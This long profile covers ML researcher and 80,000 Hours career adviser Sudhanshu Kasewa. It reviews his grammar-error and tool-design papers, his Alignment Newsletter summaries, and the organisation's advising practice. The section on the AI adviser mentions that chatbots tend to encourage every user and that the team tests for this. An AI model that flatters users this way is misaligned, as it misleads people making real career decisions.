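# Sudhanshu Kasewa: machine learning research, the Alignment Newsletter and career advising at 80,000 Hours

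## Education, industry jobs and machine learning research

Sudhanshu Kasewa is a career adviser at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit founded in 2011 that gives free career advice to people who want to work on pressing global problems. The organisation grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Kasewa's advising focuses on AI safety, which is work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems and includes research, policy and the work that supports both. Kasewa has also written newsletter summaries of research on AI alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend.

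### Jobs and degrees

Before he became an adviser, Kasewa was a consultant with large multinationals, a corporate soft-skills trainer, a research engineer at a start-up and a PhD student in robotics, according to 80,000 Hours' *Meet the team*. He worked in manufacturing, financial services and healthcare, and has degrees in mathematics, management and machine learning. Foresight Institute's *Sudhanshu Kasewa* repeats this account almost word for word, so it is hardly independent confirmation. In *We’re the 80,000 Hours Career Advising team*, a question-and-answer thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, his then colleague Abigail Hoskin wrote that he had been a machine learning engineer at a start-up, had done machine learning research in academia and had spent some time in human resources and consulting. None of the three sources gives dates, employers or universities, and he may not have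 held the jobs in the order listed.

Two of Kasewa's papers show where he did research. *Wronging a Right* (Kasewa, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2018) lists its authors' affiliation as University College London (UCL). *Imagine That! Leveraging Emergent Affordances for 3D Tool Synthesis* (Wu, Kasewa and colleagues, 2019) lists the Applied Artificial Intelligence Lab of the Oxford Robotics Institute, which is part of the University of Oxford's engineering department. He was very probably a PhD student at Oxford, but that is an inference, since the paper doesn't list its authors' positions and neither biography names the university. Neither biography mentions whether he completed the doctorate.

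Both papers are ordinary machine learning research, one on language and one on robotics, and neither is about AI safety.

### Teaching a translation model to make mistakes

*Wronging a Right* is about software that detects grammar mistakes in the writing of people learning English. In the sentence "I wanted to goes to the beach", a detector should mark "goes" as wrong. Many correction systems then use a separate corrector to replace the marked word, in this case with "go".

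An error detector learns from sentences in which someone has already marked every mistake. Such sentences are scarce because annotators cost money, and learners and language companies may not want to share their texts. People who work on images get around a shortage of data by rotating or blurring the pictures they have, since a blurred picture of a cat still shows a cat. This doesn't work for language, because changing one letter can change a sentence's meaning or make it meaningless.

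Correct English is plentiful, so Kasewa and colleagues trained a translation model to introduce the kinds of mistakes learners make into correct sentences, and used the results as extra training material for the error detector. Mariano Felice and Zheng Yuan had explored the idea in 2014, and Marek Rei and colleagues had done it in 2017 with statistical machine translation, an older technique that needs several pieces of specialised software. The UCL group replaced this with an off-the-shelf neural network, compared ways to generate errors with it, and tested whether the errors would still be useful in a different kind of text.

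The network's encoder turns each input word into a list of numbers that reflects the word's context. Its decoder then produces the output one word at a time. At each step, an attention mechanism weights the encoder's numbers by relevance, and the decoder assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The group trained the network on the FCE corpus, a collection of texts from the First Certificate in English examination in which annotators had corrected the learners' mistakes. The input was the corrected sentence, and the target output was the sentence the learner had written.

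Something still has to pick a word from the decoder's probabilities, and the group tried three methods. Argmax always takes the most probable word. It is fast, but it cannot be relied on for rare words, and many errors are rare. Temperature sampling draws a word at random after reshaping the probabilities:

$$\tilde{p}_i = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the decoder's probability for word $i$, and $\tau$ is the temperature. At $\tau = 1$ the probabilities are unchanged, and as $\tau$ falls towards 0 the draw approaches argmax. The group set $\tau$ to 0.05, which raises every probability to the 20th power. If the only two candidate words have probabilities of 60% and 40%, the first is then drawn about 3,300 times as often as the second. If they have 51% and 49%, the first is drawn only about 69% of the time. So at this setting the randomness matters mostly when the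 model gives the top words nearly equal probabilities.

Either method can produce a sentence that is improbable as a whole, because each accounts only for the probability of the next word. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial sentences, extending all of them and retaining the most likely ones. With 11 candidates, it took 11.3 times as long as argmax.

Some of the results look quite natural. In one sentence "promised" became "promissed", and "At the moment I'm in Spain" turned into "During the moment I'm in Spain".

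Before a detector could use the damaged sentences, the group had to label each word as correct or incorrect. They aligned each damaged sentence with its original word by word, choosing the alignment that needs the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions (the Levenshtein distance). A word is incorrect if it isn't aligned with an identical word in the original. A word straight after a gap is also incorrect, because that is where a reader would notice that something is missing, as with "go" in "I wanted go to the beach". If a sentence breaks off early, its last word is incorrect. All other words are correct. The group discarded duplicates and any sentence with more than five errors.

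They applied this procedure to the FCE corpus itself (450,000 words and punctuation marks), the English Vocabulary Profile (270,000) and part of Simple Wikipedia (8.4 million). They then trained two detectors: a plain bidirectional LSTM (a standard network of the time that reads a sentence in both directions) and the stronger sequence labeller that Rei and colleagues had used. Training alternated between human-annotated and artificial sentences to keep the detectors from memorising the small real corpus or learning too much noise from the artificial one.

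### The scores

The measure throughout is the F0.5 score, which combines two quantities. Precision, $P$, is the share of flagged words that really are wrong, and recall, $R$, is the share of wrong words that the detector flags. The score is

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25 \, P R}{0.25 \, P + R}$$

and it counts precision more heavily than recall. A detector with 80% precision and 40% recall scores 66.7, while one with the figures swapped scores 44.4. That suits a teaching tool, because telling a learner that a correct word is wrong does more harm than missing a mistake.

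The table gives scores on the FCE test set and on two annotated sets from CoNLL 2014, a public competition in grammar correction. The CoNLL texts differ from the FCE texts in style and subject, and the group had no training material that matched them.

| Detector and extra training data | FCE | CoNLL 1 | CoNLL 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous best (Rei and colleagues, 2017) | 49.1 | 21.9 | 30.1 |
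| Plain LSTM, no artificial data | 43.6 | 16.6 | 24.3 |
| Plain LSTM, damaged Wikipedia | 50.6 | 24.2 | 31.7 |
| Sequence labeller, no artificial data | 48.2 | 17.4 | 25.5 |
| Sequence labeller, damaged FCE and Vocabulary Profile | 54.6 | 25.1 | 33.0 |
| Sequence labeller, all three damaged texts | 55.6 | 28.3 | 35.5 |

The best system beat the previous record by 6.5 points on the FCE test and by 6.4 and 5.4 points on the CoNLL tests. Part of that gain came from using more text, because Rei and colleagues had not used Wikipedia. The system in the fifth row is the fairer comparison because it uses the same detector and the same two source texts as the previous record. It still leads by 5.5, 3.2 and 2.9 points, which can be attributed to the neural method of making errors.

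The rest of the gain came from Wikipedia text, which added only one point on the FCE test but 3.2 and 2.5 on the CoNLL tests. CoNLL scores kept rising as the group added more Wikipedia text with inserted errors, but adding more FCE text with inserted errors did not have that effect. The network had learned its errors from exam candidates, and inserting them into encyclopedia articles helped the detector with a third kind of writing, the CoNLL texts.

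Of the three ways to choose words, beam search gave the most useful sentences when the group compared them on the Vocabulary Profile. It was also the slowest, and the record-setting mixture used only argmax and temperature sampling. The score of 28.3 was a record on a hard test, but the detector was still poor. Kasewa and colleagues judged automatic correction arguably too weak for practical use.

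### Could a person tell the difference?

The paper also claims that most of the artificial sentences pass for human writing. To check this, the group mixed 50 of them with 50 written by real learners and asked one person to pick out the artificial ones. They ran the test three times, once for each way of choosing words.

For the argmax sentences, the evaluator had a precision of 81.25% and a recall of 26%. These figures imply that the evaluator flagged 16 sentences, of which 13 were artificial and three were written by a learner, and missed the other 37 of the 50 artificial sentences. By the same arithmetic, 14 of the 22 sentences flagged for temperature sampling were artificial, as were 7 of the 14 flagged for beam search, a precision no better than chance.

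Kasewa and colleagues concluded that a few of the sentences are plainly artificial and that most are indistinguishable from real ones. The first claim is well supported, at least for argmax, because someone picking 16 sentences at random would get 13 or more right less than one time in a hundred. The second claim is weaker because the evaluator was told to flag sentences with high confidence, and a cautious judge will let many fakes through whether or not they look real. One evaluator's answers also can't show whether a trained examiner would have caught far more, or a less attentive reader fewer. The group had wanted to run the same test on the older system's sentences but could get them only for a different part of the corpus, so there is no baseline.

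The group also labelled samples of the damaged Vocabulary Profile by hand and compared their error types with those in the FCE corpus of learners' writing. Spelling mistakes were 11% of the learners' errors but only 1% to 4% of the artificial ones, because the network could produce only the particular misspellings it had seen. Among errors that belong to a part of speech, nouns accounted for 13% in the learners' writing and 35% to 43% in the artificial samples. Some of the difference may come from the labelling, since the group would not have labelled errors exactly as the original annotators did. Even so, individual sentences can look human while the collection has the wrong mix of mistakes. The mix evidently did not have to be right for training a detector, since the scores still went up.

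In 2018 a research group had to build a dedicated grammar checker and find enough examples to train it, but as of 2026 anyone can paste a paragraph into a general-purpose chatbot and ask for a corrected version.

### Designing tools in simulation

The Oxford paper is based on a puzzle used in studies of animal intelligence, in which a crow or an ape has to find a tool that will reach something out of range. In the simulation, a robot arm behind a red line must touch a green target without hitting blue obstacles. It has a stick or a hook, which may be too short, too thick or the wrong shape. Wu and colleagues wanted a system that would redesign the tool.

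Their model compresses a picture of the tool and a picture of the task into separate lists of numbers, and a decoder can rebuild a three-dimensional shape from the tool's list. A classifier uses both lists to predict whether the tool will work, having learned from examples labelled only as successes or failures. To design a tool, the system starts with an unsuitable one and calculates which small change to its numbers would most raise the predicted chance of success. It makes that change and repeats the process until the prediction passes 99.7% or it reaches 10,000 steps. The decoder then turns the final numbers into a shape. Sticks became longer or thinner, or gained a hook. One became a T, although the training data contained only sticks and hooks.

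A geometric check then tested whether the new tool could do the job. Over 1,250 trials, the system succeeded 83.8% of the time, compared with 9.8% for random changes of a similar size. A version whose numerical representation of the tool was fixed before the classifier was trained, and so could not adapt to the task, succeeded 63.6% of the time. The two versions were almost level at picking the right tool out of three, at 94.3% and 93.1%. Both could therefore recognise a suitable tool, and joint training mainly helped the system turn an unsuitable tool into a suitable one.

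That advantage varied across the five types of task. Joint training did better on all four types the systems had trained on, by as much as 96.4% to 55.6%. The jointly trained system could also design tools for the fifth type, which was absent from the training data, but its score of 86.4% was no better than the simpler version's 88.4%, a difference well within the margin of error.

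## Summaries for the Alignment Newsletter

In April 2020, the year after the Oxford paper, Kasewa was also writing for the Alignment Newsletter, which gave AI alignment researchers summaries of new research and opinions on it. Rohin Shah started the newsletter in 2018 as a PhD student at Berkeley and, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* page, kept running it after he joined DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Kasewa doesn't explain in his known pieces how he came to AI safety.

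The first issue went to Shah and one test recipient. A year later the newsletter had 889 subscribers and two more writers, according to Shah's *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019). By 2021 it had 2,443 subscribers, about 39% of whom opened a typical issue, according to his *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (2021). That is roughly 950 people, a small but specialised readership. Robert Miles recorded an audio edition. A public spreadsheet held every summary, so researchers could check whether someone had already summarised a paper.

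Each full item began with a summary, marked with the first name of the person who wrote it. That person's opinion followed in a separate paragraph under the same name, so readers could distinguish it from the paper's findings. Shah sometimes added his own opinion. Some summaries stated only the problem and the results, to help people decide whether to read the paper, while others explained the main ideas well enough that people could skip it.

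### How Shah recruited summarizers

In the summer of 2019 the newsletter slipped from weekly to fortnightly. Shah had a backlog of more than 100 articles, thought other work was more important, and was learning less from papers than he once had. He therefore advertised for people to write summaries and opinions, with a deadline of 6 September.

Applicants had to write a trial summary and opinion, and Shah expected the application to take one to four hours. He asked for good writing, basic familiarity with the arguments about AI safety and moderate knowledge of the subject they wanted to cover. He wanted people likely to write at least 20 summaries over time, including four in the first month while they learned the job. Someone with deep expertise in a subject the newsletter rarely covered could instead summarise the relevant papers for at least six months. Contributors would get practice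 in analytical writing and a reason to read papers. They might also be paid, since Shah expected he could get a grant if he decided it was worth the paperwork.

He also wanted opinions other than his own. He wrote that his views had become idiosyncratic and that he had grown worse at reading a post from its author's perspective. He thought he would now do less well at an Ideological Turing Test, in which a person tries to state an opposing position so faithfully that its supporters would think one of them had written it.

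Later that month, *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), reported eight active summarizers, all with the option of being paid. Shah was doing his doctorate at CHAI, a Berkeley group. Kasewa may have joined through this call, but neither announcement names him, and his earliest known items came out seven months after the deadline.

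The contributors' share of the summaries varied from issue to issue. They wrote one of the eight in #94, six of the ten in #95 and two of the eight in #109. By 2021 Shah had nine contributors on his list, but more than half had stopped writing and the others wrote only occasionally, so most of the content was his. He still counted the recruitment as a success, because it had brought back the weekly schedule and saved him time. But the wider range of opinion he had wanted in 2019 didn't last. By then he was choosing articles partly by how well they fitted his own understanding of alignment, and he decided not to keep replacing the contributors who left.

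The newsletter itself stopped the following year. In July 2022, after a gap of several months, Shah explained in *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* that he had been busy and a bit tired of writing it. The last issue listed in *Alignment Newsletter* (Shah, 2018) is #173, from the same month.

### Agent57

At least three items carry the words "summarized by Sudhanshu", two in Alignment Newsletter #95 (April 2020) and one in #109 (summer 2020). He may well have written more, since Shah asked new contributors for 20 summaries. All three items cover advances in AI capabilities rather than alignment research. Two are about reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, and the third is about the automatic design of learning algorithms.

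The best-known of the three systems is Agent57, which Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, presented as the first such agent to beat the human baseline on all 57 games in a standard set of Atari games. Researchers compare scores across the games with the human-normalised score:

$$\text{HNS} = \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random play}}{\text{human score} - \text{random play}}$$

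A score of 0 means the agent does no better than pressing buttons at random, and 1 means it matches the average human player. Averages can mislead, because an agent that scores 10 on one game and 0 on another averages 5 despite learning nothing about the second. Kasewa therefore stressed that Agent57 scored above 1 on every game, using the same settings for all of them.

Some games give almost no points until the player has done many things right, so an agent that cares only about points has nothing to learn from. Agent57's predecessor, Never Give Up, dealt with this by adding a reward for curiosity: it kept a memory of what it had already seen and earned a bonus for reaching something unfamiliar. Kasewa picked out two changes in Agent57. The first was to estimate the two kinds of reward separately and then add them:

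$$Q = Q_{\text{points}} + \beta \, Q_{\text{curiosity}}$$

Here $Q$ is the total reward the agent expects from an action, and $\beta$ sets the weight given to curiosity. The second was a controller that chooses among many policies (rules for acting), some more exploratory than others, and favours those that help most at that stage of training.

Kasewa considered the result an important milestone in DeepMind's work towards more general agents, but he also saw in it "engineered sophistry", a remarkable set of parts that patched known weaknesses without much insight into how to make agents more general. He hoped for one trained agent that could play several games, and for agents that need less tuning. He also noted that training used 256 copies of the agent to collect tens of billions of frames, and concluded that for now the method suited only simulated environments. That conclusion is hard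 to dispute, since ten billion frames at 60 frames a second amount to more than five years of continuous play, and few robots would last through that much trial and error.

*Outperforming the human Atari benchmark*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes Agent57 as "DQN after five years of iteration and testing", DQN being DeepMind's original Atari agent. Its author took this as a reason to give engineering and data a little more weight in explaining progress than before, whereas Kasewa treated the lack of a new idea mainly as a shortcoming. In the same issue of the newsletter, Shah summarised a post by Katja Grace, who pointed out that the median answer in a 2016 survey was only a 10% chance that AI could outperform professional game testers on all Atari games by 2021, and a 50% chance by 2026.

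Later work bore out Kasewa's two main complaints by fixing the problems he had identified. In 2022 DeepMind's Gato used a single network with one set of weights to play many Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a real robot arm. It learned largely by imitating recordings of specialised agents, so its generality came from broad training data and owed little to better exploration. In the same year another DeepMind agent, MEME, beat the human baseline on all 57 games with about 200 times less experience than Agent57, though it still needed about two and a half months of play per game.

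He seems to have been less right about engineering. The general-purpose systems of 2026 owe a great deal to scale and to patiently combining known parts, which is closer to the forum post's lesson than to his.

### Two papers on evolution

Kasewa's other item in #95 covered AutoML-Zero, a project by Esteban Real, Chen Liang and colleagues to have a computer invent machine learning algorithms. Earlier systems of this kind searched only a small part of the design, such as the shape of a neural network, and people fixed the rest. Kasewa noted that an elaborate search of such a narrow space often did only slightly better than random guessing.

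Real and colleagues removed most of the constraints. Each candidate program had three functions, for setting up its variables, making predictions and learning from examples. All three started empty, and the search filled them with operations from a list of more than 50, taken from arithmetic, trigonometry, linear algebra, probability and pre-calculus. Random search did very poorly, because hardly any possible programs do anything useful. Evolutionary search keeps the better programs and makes small changes to them, so it can build on partial success. It found a simple neural network, gradient descent (the standard way of training one) and several other techniques that researchers already used.

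Kasewa concluded that the tools now existed to evolve learning algorithms from scratch. He liked that the output was computer code, which people might be able to analyse mathematically, and he thought powerful future AI systems might use such techniques to discover solutions.

The first conclusion was generous. Rediscovering gradient descent shows that the search works, but finding something new is harder, and people had still chosen the list of operations. The forecast has held up well, although "may employ" is a weak claim. In 2023 Google researchers, including Real and Liang, used evolutionary search over programs to find Lion, a new method for training neural networks, but they started from an existing human design rather than an empty program. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, uses a language model to propose changes to code and keeps the versions that score best. It has found new algorithms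 for multiplying matrices and a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres. Evolutionary search can now make discoveries, mostly by building on human designs or the knowledge in language models.

The item in #109 was on *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, by Yujin Tang and colleagues, which had just won a best paper award at the evolutionary computation conference GECCO. Their agent learned to drive a simulated car, among other tasks, from images. It divided each image into small patches, ranked them by importance and passed only the top few to the part that chose an action. This hard cut-off is awkward for gradient descent, which depends on small changes in a network's weights producing small changes in its output. Tang and colleagues instead trained the agent by evolution, which requires only a final score for each candidate. The agent had a few thousand parameters,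 about a thousandth as many as a competing network. Anyone could see which patches it was using, and it coped well when they altered parts of the image that didn't matter to the task.

Kasewa was pleased to see an evolutionary method beat "GPU-hungry deep neural networks", because many weak computers can share the work of testing candidates. He was less sure about tasks where rewards are rare, because evolution has no basis for choosing between candidates if nearly all of them score zero. Agent57's curiosity bonus was meant to solve this problem. He also thought the evolved agent's narrow attention probably left it open to even simple adversarial attacks, which are deliberate changes to the image that make the agent fail.

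The paper itself gave some support to the second doubt. When Tang and colleagues replaced the grass beside the track with random noise, the agent's attention shifted from the road to the noise. This suggests that an attacker would only need to put something more eye-catching in view, though the noise was not a deliberate attack. His hope for cheap hardware has held up less well, since the leading AI systems of 2026 are very large networks trained by gradient descent on specialised chips.

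Nobody seems to have challenged these judgements in the newsletter. Shah added opinions to two other contributors' items in #95, one on breaking hard questions into easier ones and one on faster training, but none to Kasewa's three.

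## Career advising at 80,000 Hours

Kasewa seems to have become a career adviser in 2022, the year the newsletter ended, though no source gives an exact date. According to Foresight Institute's 2026 biography, he had spoken to more than 1,600 people about their careers over the previous four years. He also led a careers session at the 2022 EA Global in Washington, an effective altruism conference, for people who had some ideas about what to work on but were still unsure (Kasewa, 2022, *Workshop*).

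In September 2023, Hoskin introduced him and four other advisers in the team's question session on the EA Forum. He was the only one of the five whom 80,000 Hours still listed as an adviser in late 2026.

His 1,600 conversations average 400 a year. In the 2023 session, his colleague Matt Reardon, who posts as Mjreard, said a full-time adviser has about 400 calls a year. Reardon roughly estimated that each advisee takes 2.25 hours of focused work, including preparation, the call, notes, introductions and later emails. At that rate, Kasewa's conversations took about 3,600 hours, or 900 a year, which is roughly half of a full-time job. Advisers spend the rest of their time keeping up with the news and the job market, and working on the team's own projects.

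The biography's figure of 1,600 is a number of people, some of whom may have met him at a conference and never had a formal call. The team held 1,507 calls in 2023 and 1,317 in 2024, according to its review of 2023 to mid-2025 (80,000 Hours, 2025). If all 1,600 were calls, he handled between a quarter and a third of the team's calls.

### Before, during and after a call

An application takes about ten minutes. According to 80,000 Hours' *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*, an automated system helps review it, using criteria based on more than 20,000 applications that staff had read. The decision can take effect without human review where the organisation is highly confident that the system agrees with its staff. Competition for calls has grown, from one call for every four applications in 2022 to one for every seven in 2024. Successful applicants choose an adviser,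 book a video call and send some more information.

Huon Porteous, who led the advising team and now directs career services, described a typical day as an hour of preparation, three hours of calls and an hour of following up with earlier advisees, with the rest spent on projects and study.

During the call, the adviser must quickly work out what the advisee could do unusually well and whether they have a realistic picture of the problem they want to work on. 80,000 Hours' *Open position* (2026), an advertisement for new advisers, adds that the adviser must also judge which introduction or piece of pushback is most likely to change what the person does next. Many advisees know their own field better than the adviser does. Alex Lawsen, who managed the advisers until shortly before the 2023 session, trained them to begin with questions, check their understanding with the advisee and only then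 make suggestions. These were usually next steps or things to test, and seldom a ten-year plan.

After the call, advisees receive notes, answers to questions from the call, and introductions to experts or employers. The team records most calls, with permission, so that colleagues can comment on them. Lawsen had given detailed feedback on more than 100. Advisees can also report problems, and can do so anonymously in the later surveys. Few people said that the service had harmed them, and the most common reason they gave was that it had turned them down.

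### The automated adviser

Someone in the 2023 session asked why 80,000 Hours had no chatbot. One team member answered that bad advice would damage its reputation and that anyone could ask ChatGPT to act as an adviser. Another wrote that Kasewa was "quite keen" on the idea.

80,000 Hours eventually came round to AI advising. In late 2025 it introduced a test version, AdvisorBot, to help advisees prepare for calls, according to its *Half-year update*. By September 2026 anyone could use AdvisorBot's successor without applying (Addison, De Leo and Cheng, 2026, *AI Uplift for Careers*). It runs on Anthropic's Claude Fable, can search the whole job board, remembers what users have said and emails them about deadlines. JP Addison, who wrote the post, had seen it give poorly calibrated answers and recommended discussing its conclusions with a friend or mentor. The team also tests whether it will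 agree with a user who correctly thinks a job is out of reach, since chatbots tend to encourage everyone.

80,000 Hours' *Personalised career advice* now tells newcomers to start with the AI adviser and apply for a human one when they want to go deeper. Kasewa's calls therefore probably include less explanation of basic ideas and more of what the software can't do well, such as vouching for someone to an employer. 80,000 Hours evidently still wants human advisers, since it advertised in 2026 for up to three more, each to hold 10 to 12 conversations a week. It expected them to know two or three subjects well enough to argue with senior people who work in them.

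### What counts as success

Kasewa says he aims to get people to do something more impactful than they would have done without speaking to him. Mostly this means making them more familiar with AI safety, more excited about it or more active in it. He also shares resources and introduces advisees to people who can help them more than he can.

The aim is a comparison between two lives:

$$\text{effect of a call} = I_{\text{with call}} - I_{\text{without call}}$$

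Here $I$ is the good the advisee goes on to do. Only one of the two outcomes ever happens. Suppose an engineer talks to Kasewa in March, applies for a fellowship in April and gets a research job a year later. The call may have caused all of this, brought it forward by a few months, or made no difference because the engineer was going to apply anyway. The last case is a serious possibility because 80,000 Hours selects people who are already able and interested. And if the engineer took a place that would otherwise have gone to someone nearly as good, the gain is only the difference between the two of them.

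The organisation's figures don't settle the matter. It reports that 95% of advisees would recommend the service and that 76% said they had changed their plans to something with a higher impact. The second figure is closer to measuring what Kasewa wants to achieve, but it relies on advisees to judge both their new plans and what caused them, and there is no comparison group. Usefulness ratings mostly measure whether people liked the conversation. The average in 2024 was 6.03 out of 7. The AI adviser scored 6.0 from 911 responses, but it asks for a rating after only a few messages, before anyone's career could have changed.

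80,000 Hours uses a stricter count for its headhunting service, which sends employers lists of candidates, by looking for hires that probably would not have happened otherwise. By mid-2025 it had learnt of 24 placements on which its 491 searches since 2023 had some such effect. The same review has no equivalent figure for advising, where the route from conversation to job is longer and harder to trace. A lottery among borderline applicants would give a better measure of advising's effect, though it would need years of follow-up. According to the 2026 advertisement, a new adviser's tasks might include designing analyses that show "whether advising is working".

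### The follow-up email

Kasewa has published an email he sends to advisees that illustrates how he works. In it, he asks them to write down about five things they are uncertain about, and what each answer would mean for their decision. A question belongs on the list only if a different answer would lead to a different choice. He then asks for two to four actions that would reduce the uncertainty, and whether any of them is especially easy, such as reading something or talking to a person in the relevant job.

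A software engineer wondering whether to leave her job for AI safety research might write down five questions: would she enjoy research, could she get a place on a programme, could she live on the stipend, would her employer take her back, and which branch of research matters most? The last question can wait if she would make the same move this year whatever the answer, even though it sounds the most important. She can check the stipend in five minutes. To find out whether she likes research, she could spend two weekends trying to reproduce a published result.

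The email doesn't use the term, but this is what decision theorists call the value of information:

$$\text{value of an answer} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_a U(a \mid \text{answer})\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[U(a)\right]$$

Here $a$ is an option, $U$ is how good it turns out to be, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over what might be true. Suppose the engineer scores staying at 0, moving at +10 if research suits her and moving at −6 if it doesn't, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that it will. Moving is then worth 3 − 4.2 = −1.2 on average, so without more information she should stay. If the two weekends would tell her reliably whether research suits her, she would move only if it does, and her expected score would rise from 0 to 3. Answering a question adds nothing to her expected score if her best choice is the same whatever the answer.

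One advisee told Kasewa that the email had been at the top of their pile for weeks. Each time they tried to reply, they acted on the prompts instead and no longer needed to write back. Kasewa was pleased, and suggested that other people use such prompts for a weekly check-in. The story also shows why his work is hard to evaluate, since this advisee would look like a failure in a record of replies.

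The exercise depends on the advisee knowing what to be uncertain about. A newcomer may not realise that a whole type of job exists, and is more likely to find out by talking to someone who has met 1,600 people in the same position than by doing the exercise alone.

### His advice on getting into AI safety

Kasewa has given most of his public advice in short posts and in written answers to questions from ARBOx, an AI safety training course in Oxford.

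When people complain that moving into AI safety takes too long, Kasewa answers that changing career takes time in any field. People get an MBA to move into management or a PhD to do particle physics, whereas AI safety has no fixed requirement for a degree, experience or location. He thinks the move looks slow because large companies in mature industries can hire promising beginners and train them on the job for years, which nobody counts as part of the career change. He concedes that a secure job is much better than a string of fellowships and grants. The difference matters a good deal, since the company trainee draws a salary throughout, while someone entering AI safety may have to live on savings for the same years. The people he has seen move quickly were exceptionally inclined to act.

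When asked whether to do an independent project or join a fellowship such as SPAR or MATS, Kasewa replied "Why not both?" In these fellowships, newcomers do supervised AI safety work for a fixed term. If someone must choose, he thinks a fellowship is probably better at present, because employers value some of them and because they provide a mentor, a well-defined project, deadlines and colleagues. For its summer 2027 programme, MATS offers a stipend of $19,200, free housing and $24,000 of computing. It reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in the field, though that figure is partly a result of whom it admits.

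He makes an exception for people who are very good at working alone, citing Neel Nanda, a well-known researcher who didn't need a fellowship. Either way, he wants people to produce AI safety work that teaches them something, shows others that they have learned it and attracts feedback, and to revise that work when the feedback is good.

In his experience, people who work independently often get too little done or hear too little criticism, and many are isolated. He recommends some system of accountability, a group of people to ask for comments, and a shared place to work, preferably a physical one. Others spend nearly all their time on one activity, such as reading, but he thinks every week should include some reading, some output and some conversation. He also thinks people who work alone should help those with less experience, because people improve by teaching. A fellowship provides most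 of these things automatically, which is perhaps the best argument for preferring one, as he does.

One of his colleagues in the 2023 session did not like the independent route even as a second choice. This adviser preferred that people learn in a PhD programme or in industry, and expected to become isolated and anxious if working independently.

Kasewa's last piece of advice is about evidence. Employers want good judgement, knowledge of the field and a willingness to get things done, but he finds that job-seekers mainly stumble over *showing* that they have these qualities. MATS's admissions for summer 2026 bear this out. According to MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* (2026), a language model screened the applications and then graded them. On the track for experimental research, the score was

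$$S = 0.50\,R + 0.35\,T + 0.15\,P$$

where $R$ is research skill, $T$ is technical ability and $P$ is soft skills. MATS multiplied $R$ by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.6 if it was distant. On a scale of 100, a researcher from a distant field with a 90 would therefore count as a 54 and fall behind a directly relevant applicant with a 60. A strong scientist can make up that ground with one visible piece of AI safety work.

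### Do advisers send everyone into AI safety?

A questioner in the 2023 session had heard a joke that the calls weren't worth the time because advisers "just tell everyone to go into AI safety", and wanted figures to refute it, but the team had none. An adviser replied that most calls cover several problems, that the decision is the advisee's, and that people don't last in work that doesn't interest them. Some team members had considered AI safety and found that it wasn't for them. The same adviser added that 97% of their own advisees had rated the call at least 4 out of 7, and 75% had rated it 6 or 7. Those ratings cover only one adviser's calls, and an advisee can find even a one-sided call useful. A franker answer in the session was that the team was certainly more likely to point people towards AI safety than away from it.

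The objection has become stronger since then. In early 2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) announced that it would focus its proactive effort on helping the world get safely through the arrival of AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, which it thought plausible by 2030. Porteous confirmed that applicants who weren't mainly interested in AI would face a higher bar. So the result will be lopsided even if nobody on the call pushes AI, because the service selects people who lean towards AI, the advisers know most about AI, and their employer ranks it first. In *Should EA group organisers still recommend 80k advising*, a commenter concluded that "all roads here lead to AI" and that organisers should send only people who were leaning that way or might suit the work, and should warn them first. Rocky, a reader of the announcement, regretted the loss of a service that could help people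 who didn't share a particular worldview, and would have preferred a separate organisation for AI.

80,000 Hours replied that it had to decide how to use its staff, and that its website didn't convey how urgent it believed AI to be. It also said that not everyone who wants to do good should work on AI. Porteous wrote that the team would still talk to people considering its other top problems, including animal welfare. 80,000 Hours (2026) wrote in its strategy that it would change its focus if it stopped believing that AI was the most pressing problem.

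The calls lean heavily towards AI, as Kasewa openly acknowledges when stating his aim, though the joke doesn't describe every call. Whether this is a fault depends largely on whether 80,000 Hours is right about the risk. Someone who disagrees can learn about this focus beforehand, since the advising page now lists an interest in reducing risks from AI among the things 80,000 Hours looks for. Someone undecided has more reason for caution and would benefit from a second opinion from an adviser with different priorities.

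### More applicants than places

The other complaint in the session came from someone who had applied to more than five fellowships, each with several times as many applicants as places. If the field already turns most people away, persuading more of them to apply mainly increases competition for the same places. Rejected applicants lose time and confidence, and successful ones displace someone almost as good, so the adviser's effect could be close to zero even if every advisee is very happy with the advice.

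The advisers agreed that the shortage of mentors was frustrating and reduced the value of trying to enter technical research. They still thought it was often worth trying for people who suited it, especially through a PhD or a software job, because machine learning skills are useful elsewhere if the plan fails. They saw more openings in policy. They were also looking for senior people who could become mentors, and encouraging others to found organisations. One of them admitted underestimating how hard technical jobs were to get, and felt bad about it.

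Admission to MATS has become much harder since Kasewa started. According to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, the acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, when about 7% of those who completed every stage were accepted. In summer 2026, about 120 of roughly 2,200 applicants (5.5%) received offers. The rate may have stopped falling, partly because MATS has more places. It had 98 fellows and 57 mentors in summer 2025 (MATS, *Summer 2025*) and planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026 (MATS, *Summer 2026*). It has also begun to run three programmes a year (MATS, 2026).

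Ten applications with a 5% chance each would give a 40% chance of at least one offer if the decisions were independent, but programmes look for similar things, so a weak applicant can fail at all ten for the same reason. Applying also takes a lot of time. One applicant, yeedrag, spent 22 hours on MATS alone, including two tests, and got no offer, though some of the answers could be reused elsewhere (*2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, 2025). In a discussion of *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised*, another applicant described six months of reading 80,000 Hours and applying to "fellowship after fellowship without success".

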